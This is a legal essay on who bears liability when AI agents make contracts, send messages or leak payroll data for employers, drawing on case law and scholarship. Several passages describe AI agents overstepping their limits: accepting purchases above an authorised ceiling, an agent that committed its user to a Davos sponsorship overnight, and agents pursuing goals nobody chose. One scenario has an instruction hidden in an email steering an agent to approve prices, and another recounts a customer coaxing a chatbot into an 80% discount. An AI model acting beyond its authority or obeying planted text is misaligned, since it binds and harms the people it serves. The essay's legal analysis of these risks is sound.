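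Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the Restatement treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", not as legal agents. Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that courts should still apply apparent authority to customer-service chatbots, because the business chooses and controls the software, while customers cannot tell which promises the business has authorised. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) instead proposes that engineers prevent unauthorised actions, partly through the interfaces that connect an agent to other systems.

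Treating the agent as equipment could be worse for the company than treating it as an employee, because a message sent through the company's own equipment is the company's message. An employee can exceed her authority, so if the agent is treated like one, the company can at least argue that the supplier should not have believed the agent had the power to buy.

An inbox agent often writes from an employee's account and in her name, so the supplier may think she wrote the reply. A court would then ask what the company had led the supplier to believe about her, rather than about the agent. Her job would matter, because a supplier has much more reason to believe that the head of purchasing can commit the company than that an intern can.

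### Statutes that let software make contracts

In 2000 Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN). It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates an action or responds to electronic records without a person's review at the time. An inbox agent easily fits this definition. Under the Act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not specify when an action is attributable, and Baker McKenzie concludes that Congress left this to the courts.

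The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, as it appears in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The company therefore cannot escape a contract merely because nobody read the supplier's offer or the reply.

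UETA covers attribution in more detail than E-SIGN. Under section 9, a record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comments extend this to the acts of the person's electronic agent, which they describe as a tool. But their example is a computer that orders goods within parameters set by its owner. The drafters assumed programs could not go beyond their programming, although they expected that courts might one day have to deal with programs that learn. Both statutes let software form a contract, but neither specifies whether a company must honour an acceptance it had forbidden.

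A company is unlikely to escape a contract just because no human signed it. In the United States, a sale of goods for $500 or more generally needs a signed record. E-SIGN requires a "person" to intend the signature, which includes companies but not programs. However, UETA's drafters treated a name that a company's ordering program adds automatically as the company's own signature. In *Neocleous v. Rees* (2019), an English judge accepted an automatic email footer as a signature on an agreement to sell land.

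English law also recognises contracts that software makes. In a 2007 tax case about insurance software, the High Court said that policies the software generated under the insurers' own criteria bound the insurers even before they knew the policies existed. The EU's e-commerce directive requires member states to allow electronic contracts but leaves national law to decide whom they bind, so the Madrid office has to consult Spanish rules on authority.

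### Four versions of the acceptance

#### A price within the limit

If the supplier had asked for $38,000, the company would have to buy the chairs, because it authorised purchases up to $40,000 and chose to let software make them. It would have no defence if a manager later found the same chairs elsewhere for $30,000.

#### A limit the supplier could not see

At $50,000 the company probably has to honour the deal, particularly if the agent had accepted earlier offers and the company had paid for them. The company has a stronger case for refusing if this was the first order, if the price was unusually large for the employee whose account the agent used, or if it had told the supplier that large orders needed a signed purchase order. Few US decisions mention AI agents, so this is a prediction based on older rules.

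The company can limit its loss by acting quickly. If it refuses the chairs and the supplier resells them for $46,000, the supplier can normally recover the $4,000 difference plus its costs, not the full price.

#### An obvious pricing error

Now suppose the supplier leaves out a zero and offers the chairs for $5,000, and the agent accepts. A buyer who knows an offer contains such a mistake normally cannot hold the seller to it. But no person at the company saw the offer, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts.

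The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded through a program. In April 2017 a fault on the exchange removed most of the normal offers, and B2C2's program sold the currency ether at about 250 times its market price. The buyers' orders were also automatic. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms said completed orders were irreversible. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued the sales were invalid because of the buyers' mistake.

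The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until each sale. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake. He had added the extreme prices mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, so Quoine lost. The majority also held that the buyers had misjudged how the exchange would work and were not mistaken about a term of the contract.

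In the chairs example, a court taking this approach would examine the people who set up the inbox agent. If they told it to accept absurdly low offers because suppliers sometimes make typing errors, or if a manager noticed the agent profiting from such errors and let it continue, the supplier could get out of the contract. If they only set a limit of $40,000, the supplier would have a weaker case.

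However, the court relied on B2C2's program being *deterministic*, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. The judges could therefore work back from a trade to what the programmer intended. A language model can answer the same email differently on different days, and there may be no written rule about missing zeros. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this problem, focusing on systems that run without human supervision.

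Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a person seeing the trades would have understood. B2C2's programmer saw them the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades, because both sides recognised the mistake at once and nobody else had relied on them. His approach suits language models better, since it does not require tracing an output to someone's earlier intention. The majority objected that traders who use algorithms have given up the chance to review each deal. That objection is persuasive for trades on an automated exchange, but much less so when a supplier thought she was emailing a person.

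American law gives the supplier a better chance. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party can often cancel because of a serious mistake if the other side had *reason to know* of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. UETA also protects an individual who makes an error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no opportunity to correct it. She must promptly report the error, return anything she received and not have benefited from it. A salesperson could argue that this rule covers her missing zero, since the agent accepted before she could correct it. A company whose own agent makes the error can't use the rule and has to rely on the general law of mistake.

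The other side's knowledge also matters when the agent quotes the wrong price. Hinojosa describes an anonymous Reddit post about a customer who spent an hour persuading a small UK business's chatbot to increase a discount to 80%. If the story is true, the customer could hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the business had authorised that discount.

#### Text that an outsider planted

In the last version, the agent accepts the $50,000 offer because of an instruction hidden in an email to approve the supplier's prices. If the supplier planted the instruction, it cannot enforce the deal, because it knew the company had not really agreed.

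If someone else planted the text and the supplier knew nothing about it, the company could compare the reply to a forged message. UETA lets a company show that a record was not its act, for instance because a hacker sent it. But this case is closer to a human employee believing a lie, because nobody stole a password and the company's own software sent the reply after a stranger misled it. The majority in *Quoine* considered a similar situation and saw no reason why one person's lie should cancel a contract with an innocent third party.

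The American rule is slightly more favorable to the company. If an outsider deceives someone into making a contract, that person can often cancel it as long as the innocent other party has not yet paid, delivered or otherwise relied on it. A court would have to extend that rule to cover a planted instruction, which is not exactly a false statement. The company should still alert the supplier before the chairs ship. Whether the company should have protected the agent against planted text is a separate question of fault.

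### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A company can also owe money for a wrong answer that never became a term of a contract. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page stating that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused the discount.

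The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". It called the claim "remarkable" and rejected it because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

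In *Moffatt*, the tribunal rejected Air Canada's contractual defence because the airline had not supplied the relevant terms. It did not find that the chatbot had changed the contract, although many commentators cite the decision as if it had made a chatbot's promise binding. Hinojosa uses it to support apparent authority, a doctrine the tribunal did not discuss. The decision does not bind courts, even in Canada. It is most useful for messages that state facts, such as an agent's wrong answer to a client about whether a price includes delivery, and less useful for the chairs.

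### Promises to staff

Employees usually know more than suppliers about who can approve what. Suppose a worker asks her manager for a raise of $500 a month, and the agent replies "Approved" from the manager's account. She can probably reasonably rely on the message if managers at the company normally approve raises by email, but not if she knows that only human resources can approve them.

In most US states, an employer can reduce pay for future work after giving notice, but it owes the agreed rate for work already done. If the company discovered the message after three months, it would owe her $1,500. In the UK and Spain the mistake could cost more, because an employer there cannot simply withdraw a binding raise.

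A job applicant has less inside knowledge, and she may resign because of an offer the agent sent. In *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004), a man left his job for a new one, and the new employer then withdrew its offer. A California appeals court let him claim the future wages he lost from his old job, even though that employer could have dismissed him at any time. He relied on *promissory estoppel*, which can make a promise enforceable when someone reasonably acts on it. An applicant could use the same argument if she reasonably believed the agent's offer came from the company. In the UK, an employer that withdraws an offer after she has accepted it breaches the contract, but her compensation is usually limited to pay for the notice period.

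An agent can expose the employer to a claim by accepting a resignation the employee didn't intend. Suppose an employee writes "I can't go on like this", and the agent replies that the company accepts her resignation. In the UK, a clear resignation takes effect without the employer's acceptance, so the reply matters mainly when her words were unclear or she wrote them in anger. In *Omar v. Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023), the Employment Appeal Tribunal said the test was whether a reasonable person in the employer's position would think the employee really meant to resign. A reply sent within seconds suggests that nobody considered this. If she had not resigned, ending her employment could be a dismissal, and she might bring a claim. In the United States, whether she resigned or was dismissed could also affect her right to unemployment benefits.

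### What a disclaimer can achieve

The company might add a line to its email signature saying, "An AI assistant may have written this message, which does not bind the company." This could weaken a supplier's claim of apparent authority, because it gives the supplier a reason to doubt that the agent is authorized to buy anything. The disclaimer is more effective if the supplier saw it in earlier messages than if it first appears beneath the words "Agreed, please go ahead." It becomes less effective each time the company pays for something the agent ordered.

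Hinojosa argues that standard disclaimers should not protect a business whose chatbot speaks in its name. This is persuasive for consumers, but less so for commercial suppliers, who can more easily telephone to check. A disclaimer also protects less well against claims over incorrect information. In *Moffatt*, the correct information was one click away, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

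A specific rule is more useful than a general disclaimer. The company could write to its suppliers that it accepts orders above $40,000 only through a numbered purchase order, and follow that rule consistently. It could also block the agent from sending acceptances without a person's approval. If a general disclaimer prevents the agent's acceptances from binding the company, they do not bind the supplier either, so the supplier can withdraw a good offer after the agent has accepted it.

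## Whether an employer is vicariously liable for an AI agent

Suppose the payroll file that the agent sent to the wrong person contains the bank details of all 400 employees, and the recipient uses it to steal from some of them. The authority rules that decide whether the company must pay for the chairs do not help these workers, because nobody made an agreement with them about the file. They must show that someone committed a tort and that the company is liable for it.

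If a payroll clerk had carelessly sent the file, the company would normally be liable even if it had trained her well. This is *vicarious liability*: one party, usually an employer, answers for another's wrong without any fault of its own. The argument for extending it to software has three steps:

1. An employer answers for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their employment.
2. An inbox agent does an employee's work under the employer's control.
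3. The employer therefore answers for the misdirected payroll file.

The argument matters most when the company was careful. If the company chose the agent carelessly, the workers can sue it for that. But if it tested the agent and limited its permissions, and the agent still picked the wrong address, vicarious liability may be their only claim against the company in US tort law. If that claim fails, the workers have lost a right they had before the company replaced the clerk with software.

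### The rule for human employees

Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employer is vicariously liable for a tort that an employee commits while acting within the scope of her employment. The section defines an employee as a legal agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how she does the work. The scope of employment covers assigned work and anything else she does under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that she does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

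Scope of employment is wider than authority, because an employee can act within it while breaking the employer's rules. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus* (1862), a driver pulled his horse-drawn bus across the path of a rival's, although the company had told him in writing not to obstruct other buses. The company was liable because he was still doing his job.

The classic exception comes from *Joel v. Morison* (1834), in which the judge told the jury that a master is not liable for a servant "going on a frolic of his own". Lawyers still distinguish a *frolic*, in which the employee abandons the job for private purposes, from a *detour*, a small departure that leaves the employer liable.

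Courts and scholars justify vicarious liability on the grounds that the employer profits from the work, can insure against its risks, and is well placed to prevent accidents. These reasons apply about as well to software, which is why the argument for extending the rule to AI agents is attractive.

### Why the Restatement leaves software out

The second step is partly right, because the company does control its inbox agent. It sets the agent's permissions, can read its logs and can switch it off mid-task, which is more control than it has over a clerk.

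But an employee under section 7.07 is a kind of legal agent, and under sections 1.01 and 1.04 only a person who agrees to that role can be one. The Restatement's comment on computer programs treats them as their users' instruments, even when they malfunction unexpectedly.

The requirement of a tort is just as difficult to meet. Negligence is a failure to take the care that one owes to others, and software has no such duty. If a photocopier overheats and burns down the building next door, the neighbours look for negligence by the people who built it, maintained it or left it running overnight.

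So the conclusion does not follow under the current Restatement. That could change, because courts can depart from a Restatement, and Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that the comment describes the position "at present". The comment also cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship that took the opposite view.

Kolt, however, uses agency law as an "analytic lens" on what can go wrong when one party acts for another. The article does not ask courts to apply the doctrine to software. An AI agent may know things its user doesn't, exceed its instructions, serve someone else's interests or pass the work on to other agents. An employer could usefully ask about these risks before installing an agent, for example whether it can choose a recipient from its own search results or only from a list of approved contacts.

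### What *Mobley v. Workday* decided

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the alleged agent was Workday, the company that sells the software. People sometimes cite the case incorrectly as proof that a judge has accepted software as a legal agent.

Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He alleges that its screening tools unlawfully rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* explains that he then added the theories that Workday was an "indirect employer" or an employer's "agent".

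Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's agent theory against Workday proceed on July 12, 2024. Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* notes that the federal statutes prohibit discrimination by employers' agents as well as by employers. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. Workday used its software to do the delegated work, but Workday itself is a corporation, so it can agree to act for someone, defend a lawsuit and pay damages.

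Lin warned that an "artificial distinction" between software and human decision-makers could "potentially gut" anti-discrimination law. She meant that a company cannot avoid the statutes by automating its work. She did not hold that a program can enter into an agency relationship, though her warning makes that misreading understandable.

Agency also serves a different purpose in *Mobley*. Vicarious liability makes a principal liable for an agent's wrong, but the plaintiff used the statutes to sue the alleged agent, Workday, and did not ask the court to hold the employers liable for its conduct. The order therefore offers little support to the workers whose payroll data leaked. It is more relevant to the "disengaged" label. If the company had delegated part of its dismissal decisions to the vendor, and the labels disadvantaged older workers, those workers might be able to sue the vendor as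 well as the company.

The suit is still at an early stage, and the court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminated. In May 2025 it provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. It did so because Mobley challenged one "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. In August 2025 it ordered the production of a list of employers that had used certain AI features. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) described the case as ongoing in March 2026.

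### The case for treating software like an employee

Some scholars would change the law so that the three-step argument succeeds. They consider the current law unfair to workers, who suffer the same loss whether a clerk or a program chose the address. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not generally lower anyone's duty of care.

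Ayres and Balkin would hold the people who use AI to objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. To protect human freedom, the law sometimes asks what a person actually knew or intended. For example, US law makes it hard for public figures to sue over false statements, so that people are not afraid to speak. Software has no such freedom to protect. Ayres and Balkin compare the resulting responsibility to an employer's vicarious liability.

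A court that accepted this could ask whether a reasonable clerk would have checked the recipient's address, without asking what happened inside the model. This would give it a workable test in place of the missing tort. But Ayres and Balkin would accept negligence, strict liability or the higher duty that a trustee owes, depending on the context. In discussing defamation, they compare a language model to a defectively designed product and reject the comparison with a careless journalist. A court that saw the payroll error that way might look first at the vendor's design.

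Huberman's *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (*Osgoode Hall Law Journal*, 2021) makes a more specific proposal. A machine that learns can cause harm that nobody could have foreseen, so the victim may be unable to trace it to a careless designer or user. The victim then bears the loss, as if a natural event had caused it. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as using explosives, doesn't fit either, because the machine may be safer than the person it replaces.

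Huberman would therefore recognise autonomous machines as "pure legal agents without legal personhood". A machine could commit a wrong, and whoever deployed it would be liable if the wrong happened in the course of deployment, much as an employer is liable for an employee.

This proposal deals with both of the Restatement's obstacles. It also keeps a limit that employers should welcome, because the company would be liable only for wrongful conduct. If whoever supplied the recipient's address had made an undetectable mistake, a careful clerk would have sent the file to the same place, and the company would owe nothing on this basis.

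An agent without legal personality also has a precedent. Mukherjee and Chang recount that Roman law denied enslaved people legal personality but held masters liable for business those people conducted. A master who had ordered a transaction was fully liable. If the transaction was part of managing a fund he had entrusted to the enslaved person, his liability was limited to the value of the fund. These rules concerned commerce rather than accidents, so they show only that the law can have a category of agents without legal personality.

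Huberman had physical machines in mind, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, and the article concentrates on injury and property damage. An inbox agent is software, and the workers have lost money and privacy. The reasoning could still cover their claims, since it depends mainly on how independently the machine acts. But a trial judge would have to adopt a new legal category and then extend it, which most would not do without a statute.

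### The case against

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), by contrast, argue in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* that vicarious liability is the wrong doctrine for AI agents. They say that the employer's control over an agent is weak and constantly shifting, and that AI cannot be a legal agent because it is not a person. In their example, a hiring agent gradually begins to reject people from marginalised groups, although nobody at the company intended this. The company would benefit from its efficiency and then avoid liability by pointing to the agent's independence.

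The point about control is not very persuasive. Hospitals and airlines are liable for surgeons and pilots whose judgement no manager could replace, because the legal test includes the *right* to control the work. An employer can restrict an inbox agent far more tightly than a surgeon. The point about personhood is sound under the Restatement, but it leaves a smaller gap in liability than the hiring example suggests. US discrimination law applies to an employer's own hiring practices, whether people or programs carry them out. The gap is in ordinary tort law, when everyone at the company has taken reasonable care.

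Mukherjee and Chang suggest several alternatives for closing this gap. Organisations that deploy AI agents could take on broader responsibility for the results, perhaps reduced if they follow good practice. Developers of highly autonomous systems could face strict liability in critical fields. A levy on AI could also pay for a compensation fund, like the one for vaccine injuries in the United States. These alternatives would need new law, but courts would not have to decide whether a program behaved like a negligent person.

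Desai and Riedl have the opposite worry. If courts speak of software as if it were a person, they may eventually give it legal personality, and companies could use that to distance themselves from what the software does. Air Canada made an early attempt at something similar in *Moffatt*, where it argued unsuccessfully that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

This warning is a strong objection to proposals to make AI a legal person. It is a weaker objection to Huberman, who rejects personhood and makes the deployer pay. But comparing AI agents to employees still gives companies a defence they don't have for equipment such as photocopiers, because an employer is not liable for a "frolic", where an employee departs from the job for their own purposes.

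### When the agent drifts from its task

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how that defence might apply to a "computational frolic", in which an agent drops the goal its user set and pursues another that nobody chose. The user would no longer be vicariously liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

If the agent instead pursues the right goal by means that nobody approved, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. A company that hires a contractor specifies the result but not the method, so it is generally not liable if the method is careless. Yao would therefore look first for liability to whoever built or deployed the agent without adequate limits.

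One of Yao's examples comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unapproved means, because it was a way of getting him to Davos.

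To sort such cases, a court would examine the agent's log and ask four questions:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Do the recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
- Did the act fall within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

Suppose a manager had told the inbox agent to answer payroll queries, and it sent the file in reply to one. The log would show a goal, a step connected to it and permission to send email, but no confirmation. Under Yao's scheme this is an unapproved means, so the company would not be automatically liable as the user. But the company also deployed the agent across 400 mailboxes, and Yao would allow claims against deployers, so it might still be liable in that role.

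The comparisons to a contractor and to an employee on a frolic are both open to challenge. The rule about contractors makes sense partly because a contractor is a separate business that the victim can sue, whereas a victim can't recover damages from software. A frolic depends on the employee's private purposes, and an inbox agent has none. If the agent resembles an employee at all, sending the file to the wrong address is like a clerk doing her job badly, for which the employer would be liable.

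Moving liability to the developer could also leave the workers with nothing. US product liability mainly compensates for physical injury and damage to property, but these workers have lost money and privacy. Yao's questions are more useful for finding out what happened, and they can help even if a court rejects the comparison with a frolic.

### A careless person behind the agent

The workers don't need a new doctrine if a human employee was careless in setting up, instructing or supervising the agent. That person can commit a tort, and the ordinary rule in section 7.07 makes the company liable for it. In the running example, there are several candidates:

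- an administrator who let the agent open the payroll mailbox and send attachments outside the company without approval;
- a payroll clerk who told it to "send the file to Maria" without checking which Maria it would choose;
- a supervisor who knew that it had misdirected two emails the month before and did nothing.

The workers would have to show that one of these people failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the leak. They would not have to show that the company had hired or trained that person badly. They would also avoid the argument over whether software has duties, because their claim is about what a person did.

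In their 2026 article, Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine what goal a system pursues, what harm it could predict and what safeguards it has, as evidence of what the people behind it intended, could have foreseen and should have done. The safeguards are especially relevant to the payroll file. If the product offered an approval step for outgoing attachments and the administrator turned it off, she will need a good reason. If she left it on and the clerk approved the email without looking at the address, the clerk is the more likely defendant.

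The workers may not know who was responsible, since the company holds the settings and logs, but this does not necessarily defeat their claim. In *Cassidy v. Ministry of Health* (1951), a man lost the use of his hand after a hospital operation on two fingers. The English Court of Appeal held the hospital liable without requiring him to identify which staff member had been careless. American claimants can also usually sue the employer alone, and can demand the logs once the suit is under way.

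This route still requires at least one careless employee. If the administrator relied on sensible test results, the clerk gave a clear instruction and the supervisor had seen no earlier errors, all three acted reasonably and none committed a tort. California's ban on blaming the AI's autonomy would not change this, because it removes a defence without creating a new tort.

The workers could then argue that the company itself was negligent, for example because it assigned nobody to check the agent. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) distinguish such claims from vicarious liability. A principal that carelessly selects or supervises an agent is liable for its own fault.

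### *Morrison*, *BXB* and the British test

The leading British case on vicarious liability for leaked data also involved a payroll file. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v. Various Claimants* (2020), the supermarket chain had asked Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor, to send payroll data to its external auditors. He did so but kept a copy. Skelton resented the company for disciplining him, and he put the details of almost 100,000 employees online and later sent them to three newspapers. He went to prison, and more than 9,000 current and former employees sued Morrisons.

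Two lower courts held Morrisons vicariously liable, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because publishing the data was not part of Skelton's job. The job had given him the opportunity, and an unbroken chain of events connected the assignment to the leak, but neither was enough to make Morrisons liable. His motive also mattered, because he was trying to harm his employer and was not even misguidedly trying to do its work.

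Three years later, in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v. BXB* (2023), the Supreme Court restated the test as two stages. The case concerned a rape by an elder of the congregation.

1. **The relationship.** The wrongdoer must be an employee of the defendant or in a relationship "akin to employment". Relevant features include payment, control, how integral the work is to the organisation and whether it is for the organisation's benefit. The elder met this test.
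2. **The connection.** The wrong must be so closely connected with what the wrongdoer was authorised to do that a court can fairly regard it as done in the course of the employment. The claim failed here, because the elder was not carrying out his role when he committed the rape.

If the company in the running example had a London office, an inbox agent there would have some of the features considered at the first stage. The agent's work could be integral to the business, and would be done under the company's control and for its benefit. But both stages require someone who has committed a tort, so the British test is hard to apply to software for the same reason as the Restatement.

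If a court accepted the agent as a wrongdoer, the second stage would be easy to satisfy. The company authorised the agent to reply to payroll requests, and the agent, unlike Skelton, was not acting on a grudge. *Morrison* therefore protects an employer much less against a mistake than against a deliberate leak.

The company would not normally be liable for carelessness by the vendor's engineers unless the company had a duty that it could not delegate. In *Barclays Bank v. Various Claimants* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the bank was not vicariously liable for assaults by a doctor who examined its job applicants, because he was in business on his own account. A vendor that sells the same agent to thousands of customers is even more clearly independent.

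In Madrid, the starting point would be article 1903 of the Spanish Civil Code, which makes businesses liable for harm that their employees cause in the course of their work. A business can avoid liability by proving that it took all the care a prudent person would, although Spanish courts seldom accept this defence. The article does not cover programs, but the Madrid staff have less need of it because the GDPR gives them a claim for compensation against the company itself. In a 2024 case against the German company juris, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company cannot avoid paying just by showing that someone under its authority ignored its instructions.

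### A tool that an employee connects without permission

Suppose instead that a payroll clerk connects an outside AI agent to her work mailbox, against company policy, and the agent sends the file to a stranger. The company did not buy, choose or configure the agent, so under Huberman's theory a court would first have to decide whether the company or the clerk had deployed it.

A claim based on the clerk's own carelessness is simpler, because she is a person and plainly an employee. The workers would argue that a reasonable clerk would not have given an untested tool access to their bank details. Her breach of the policy is evidence of carelessness, though not conclusive. Her defence would be stronger if she had chosen a reputable product and instructed it to ask before sending anything, and it had sent something without asking.

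If she was careless, the next question is whether connecting the tool was within the scope of her employment. The company would rely on *Morrison* and say that her job was to process payroll, not to give outside software access to the data. The workers would reply that she was doing her assigned work by a forbidden method, like the bus driver in *Limpus*. The workers have the better argument if she was trying to answer payroll requests faster. Her reason for connecting the tool would probably lead to the same results under the Restatement and the British test:

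| Why she connected the tool | Is the employer vicariously liable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To answer payroll requests faster | Probably | She was doing her job in a forbidden way |
| For payroll work and private errands | Probably, if the tool sent the file while handling payroll mail | The harm came from the part that served the employer |
| Only to run a private business | Probably not | Her job merely gave her the opportunity |
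| To leak the file | Almost certainly not in the UK, and probably not in the US | She was acting against the employer, as Skelton was |

The middle cases depend heavily on the tool's log, which may be on the servers of a vendor that has no contract with the company. If nobody can obtain the log, a court may have to infer the tool's purpose from the employee's instructions and from what else the tool did that day.

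A written ban therefore gives the company little protection against liability for a clerk who was trying to do her job. Blocking outside tools in the administrator settings is more effective because it can prevent the leak.

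## The employer's own fault

The workers whose bank details leaked can also sue the company for its own carelessness, even if no employee was careless. They argue that the company chose the agent, connected it and left it running, and that a reasonable company would have acted differently.

In US law this is a *negligence* claim. The workers must prove that the company owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them a foreseeable kind of loss. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that these ordinary rules can handle most accidents involving AI agents, with some adjustments. Other scholars object that AI models are too opaque for a victim to prove what went wrong.

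### A duty to protect payroll data

People generally have to take reasonable care not to injure others physically. The duty is less certain here because the workers have lost money and privacy, and US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. Herbosch accepts that a company using an AI agent does not always owe a duty to the people the agent harms. The duty depends on the company's relationship with them.

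Employment is often a close enough relationship to create a duty to protect employees' data. In *Sackin v. TransPerfect* (2017), a scammer tricked a company's staff into emailing their colleagues' payroll data. A federal court in New York let the negligence claim proceed because employers who hold such data must take reasonable precautions with it. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), after hackers stole the data of 62,000 current and former employees of a hospital group.

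Some courts disagree. In *Cooney v. Chicago Public Schools* (2010), a school district mailed a list of more than 1,700 former employees, with their Social Security numbers, to the people on the list. An Illinois appeals court found no duty to protect the information, although a later Illinois decision recognised one after the state strengthened its data protection statute. In *Warren v. DSG Retail* (2021), an English court rejected a negligence claim over a hack because data protection law already covered the subject. Workers in London would therefore rely on the UK GDPR, as the Madrid staff would on the EU version.

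### Whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent

Herbosch treats the use of an AI agent as a risk the company chooses to take. The company can breach its duty by choosing an agent unsuitable for the job, supervising it too little, or continuing to use it after problems appear. For example, a decision to use the agent that was reasonable in January might be careless by March if the agent misdirected two emails in February.

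Supervision can range from checking every message to occasionally reviewing the agent's overall results. American courts sometimes decide how much is enough by using a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Under this formula, a precaution is necessary if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

Suppose a payroll leak would cost $600,000, and having a person approve every outgoing attachment would reduce the yearly chance of a leak from 4% to 1%. The approvals would save $18,000 a year on average (3% × $600,000). On this calculation, the company was careless not to require them if they took up $15,000 of staff time a year, but not if they took up $40,000. Even in the second case, requiring approval only for files from the payroll department would cost very little and prevent most of the same harm,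 so the company would struggle to justify not doing that.

More checking isn't always better. Herbosch points out that people lose concentration when they watch a routine process or see too many warnings, and would sometimes hold them to a lower standard. That is fair to a clerk who approves 200 harmless emails a day, but it helps the company less, because the company decides how many approvals to send to each clerk.

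### Causation and the opacity objection

The workers must show that proper care would probably have prevented the leak, which means a likelihood above 50%. If they complain that nobody approved the attachment, the company can reply that a reviewer might have missed the wrong address too. The workers would win this point if tests showed that reviewers catch 70% of misdirected files, but not if the figure were only 30%.

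The opacity objection applies both here and to breach. Perhaps nobody can explain why a language model chose one Maria over another. Critics argue that if an employer cannot understand the model's reasoning, it cannot tell when relying on the model is careless, and a victim cannot trace the error to anything the employer did. Even a well-built agent makes some mistakes, as human clerks do.

Herbosch replies that medicine has similar problems, since it is often unclear whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment. Some courts therefore compensate the patient for the lost chance of recovery, but they mostly limit this to medical cases. Herbosch concedes that other victims of AI would struggle to prove causation without a change in the law. One option is to make the defendant disprove causation, as the European Commission once proposed. Another is to treat keeping good logs as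 part of the duty of care.

The objection is strong against a claim about how a vendor trained its model. It is much weaker against a claim about the employer, because the workers can choose which missing precaution to complain about. If they say the agent should never have had access to the payroll file, they don't have to explain why it sent the file to Maria, because without access it could not have sent the file to anyone.

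A more transparent model would not help the workers if the company had taken every reasonable precaution, because negligence requires fault.

### Foreseeability and California's AB 316

The company only has to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact accident. Herbosch thinks foreseeability is easy to show for current AI because each system performs specific tasks and fails in familiar ways, but accepts that it could be harder to show for more general systems. An inbox agent is already fairly general, since it can write to anyone about anything. Even so, anyone who lets software send files can foresee that it might send one to the wrong person. The company would have a better argument that it could not have foreseen the harm if the agent had used a worker's bank details to take out a loan in her name.

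The company might also blame the recipient who stole the money. In *Dittman*, the hospital group similarly blamed the hackers. The court rejected that argument because the group had created the risk by storing the data without adequate protection.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

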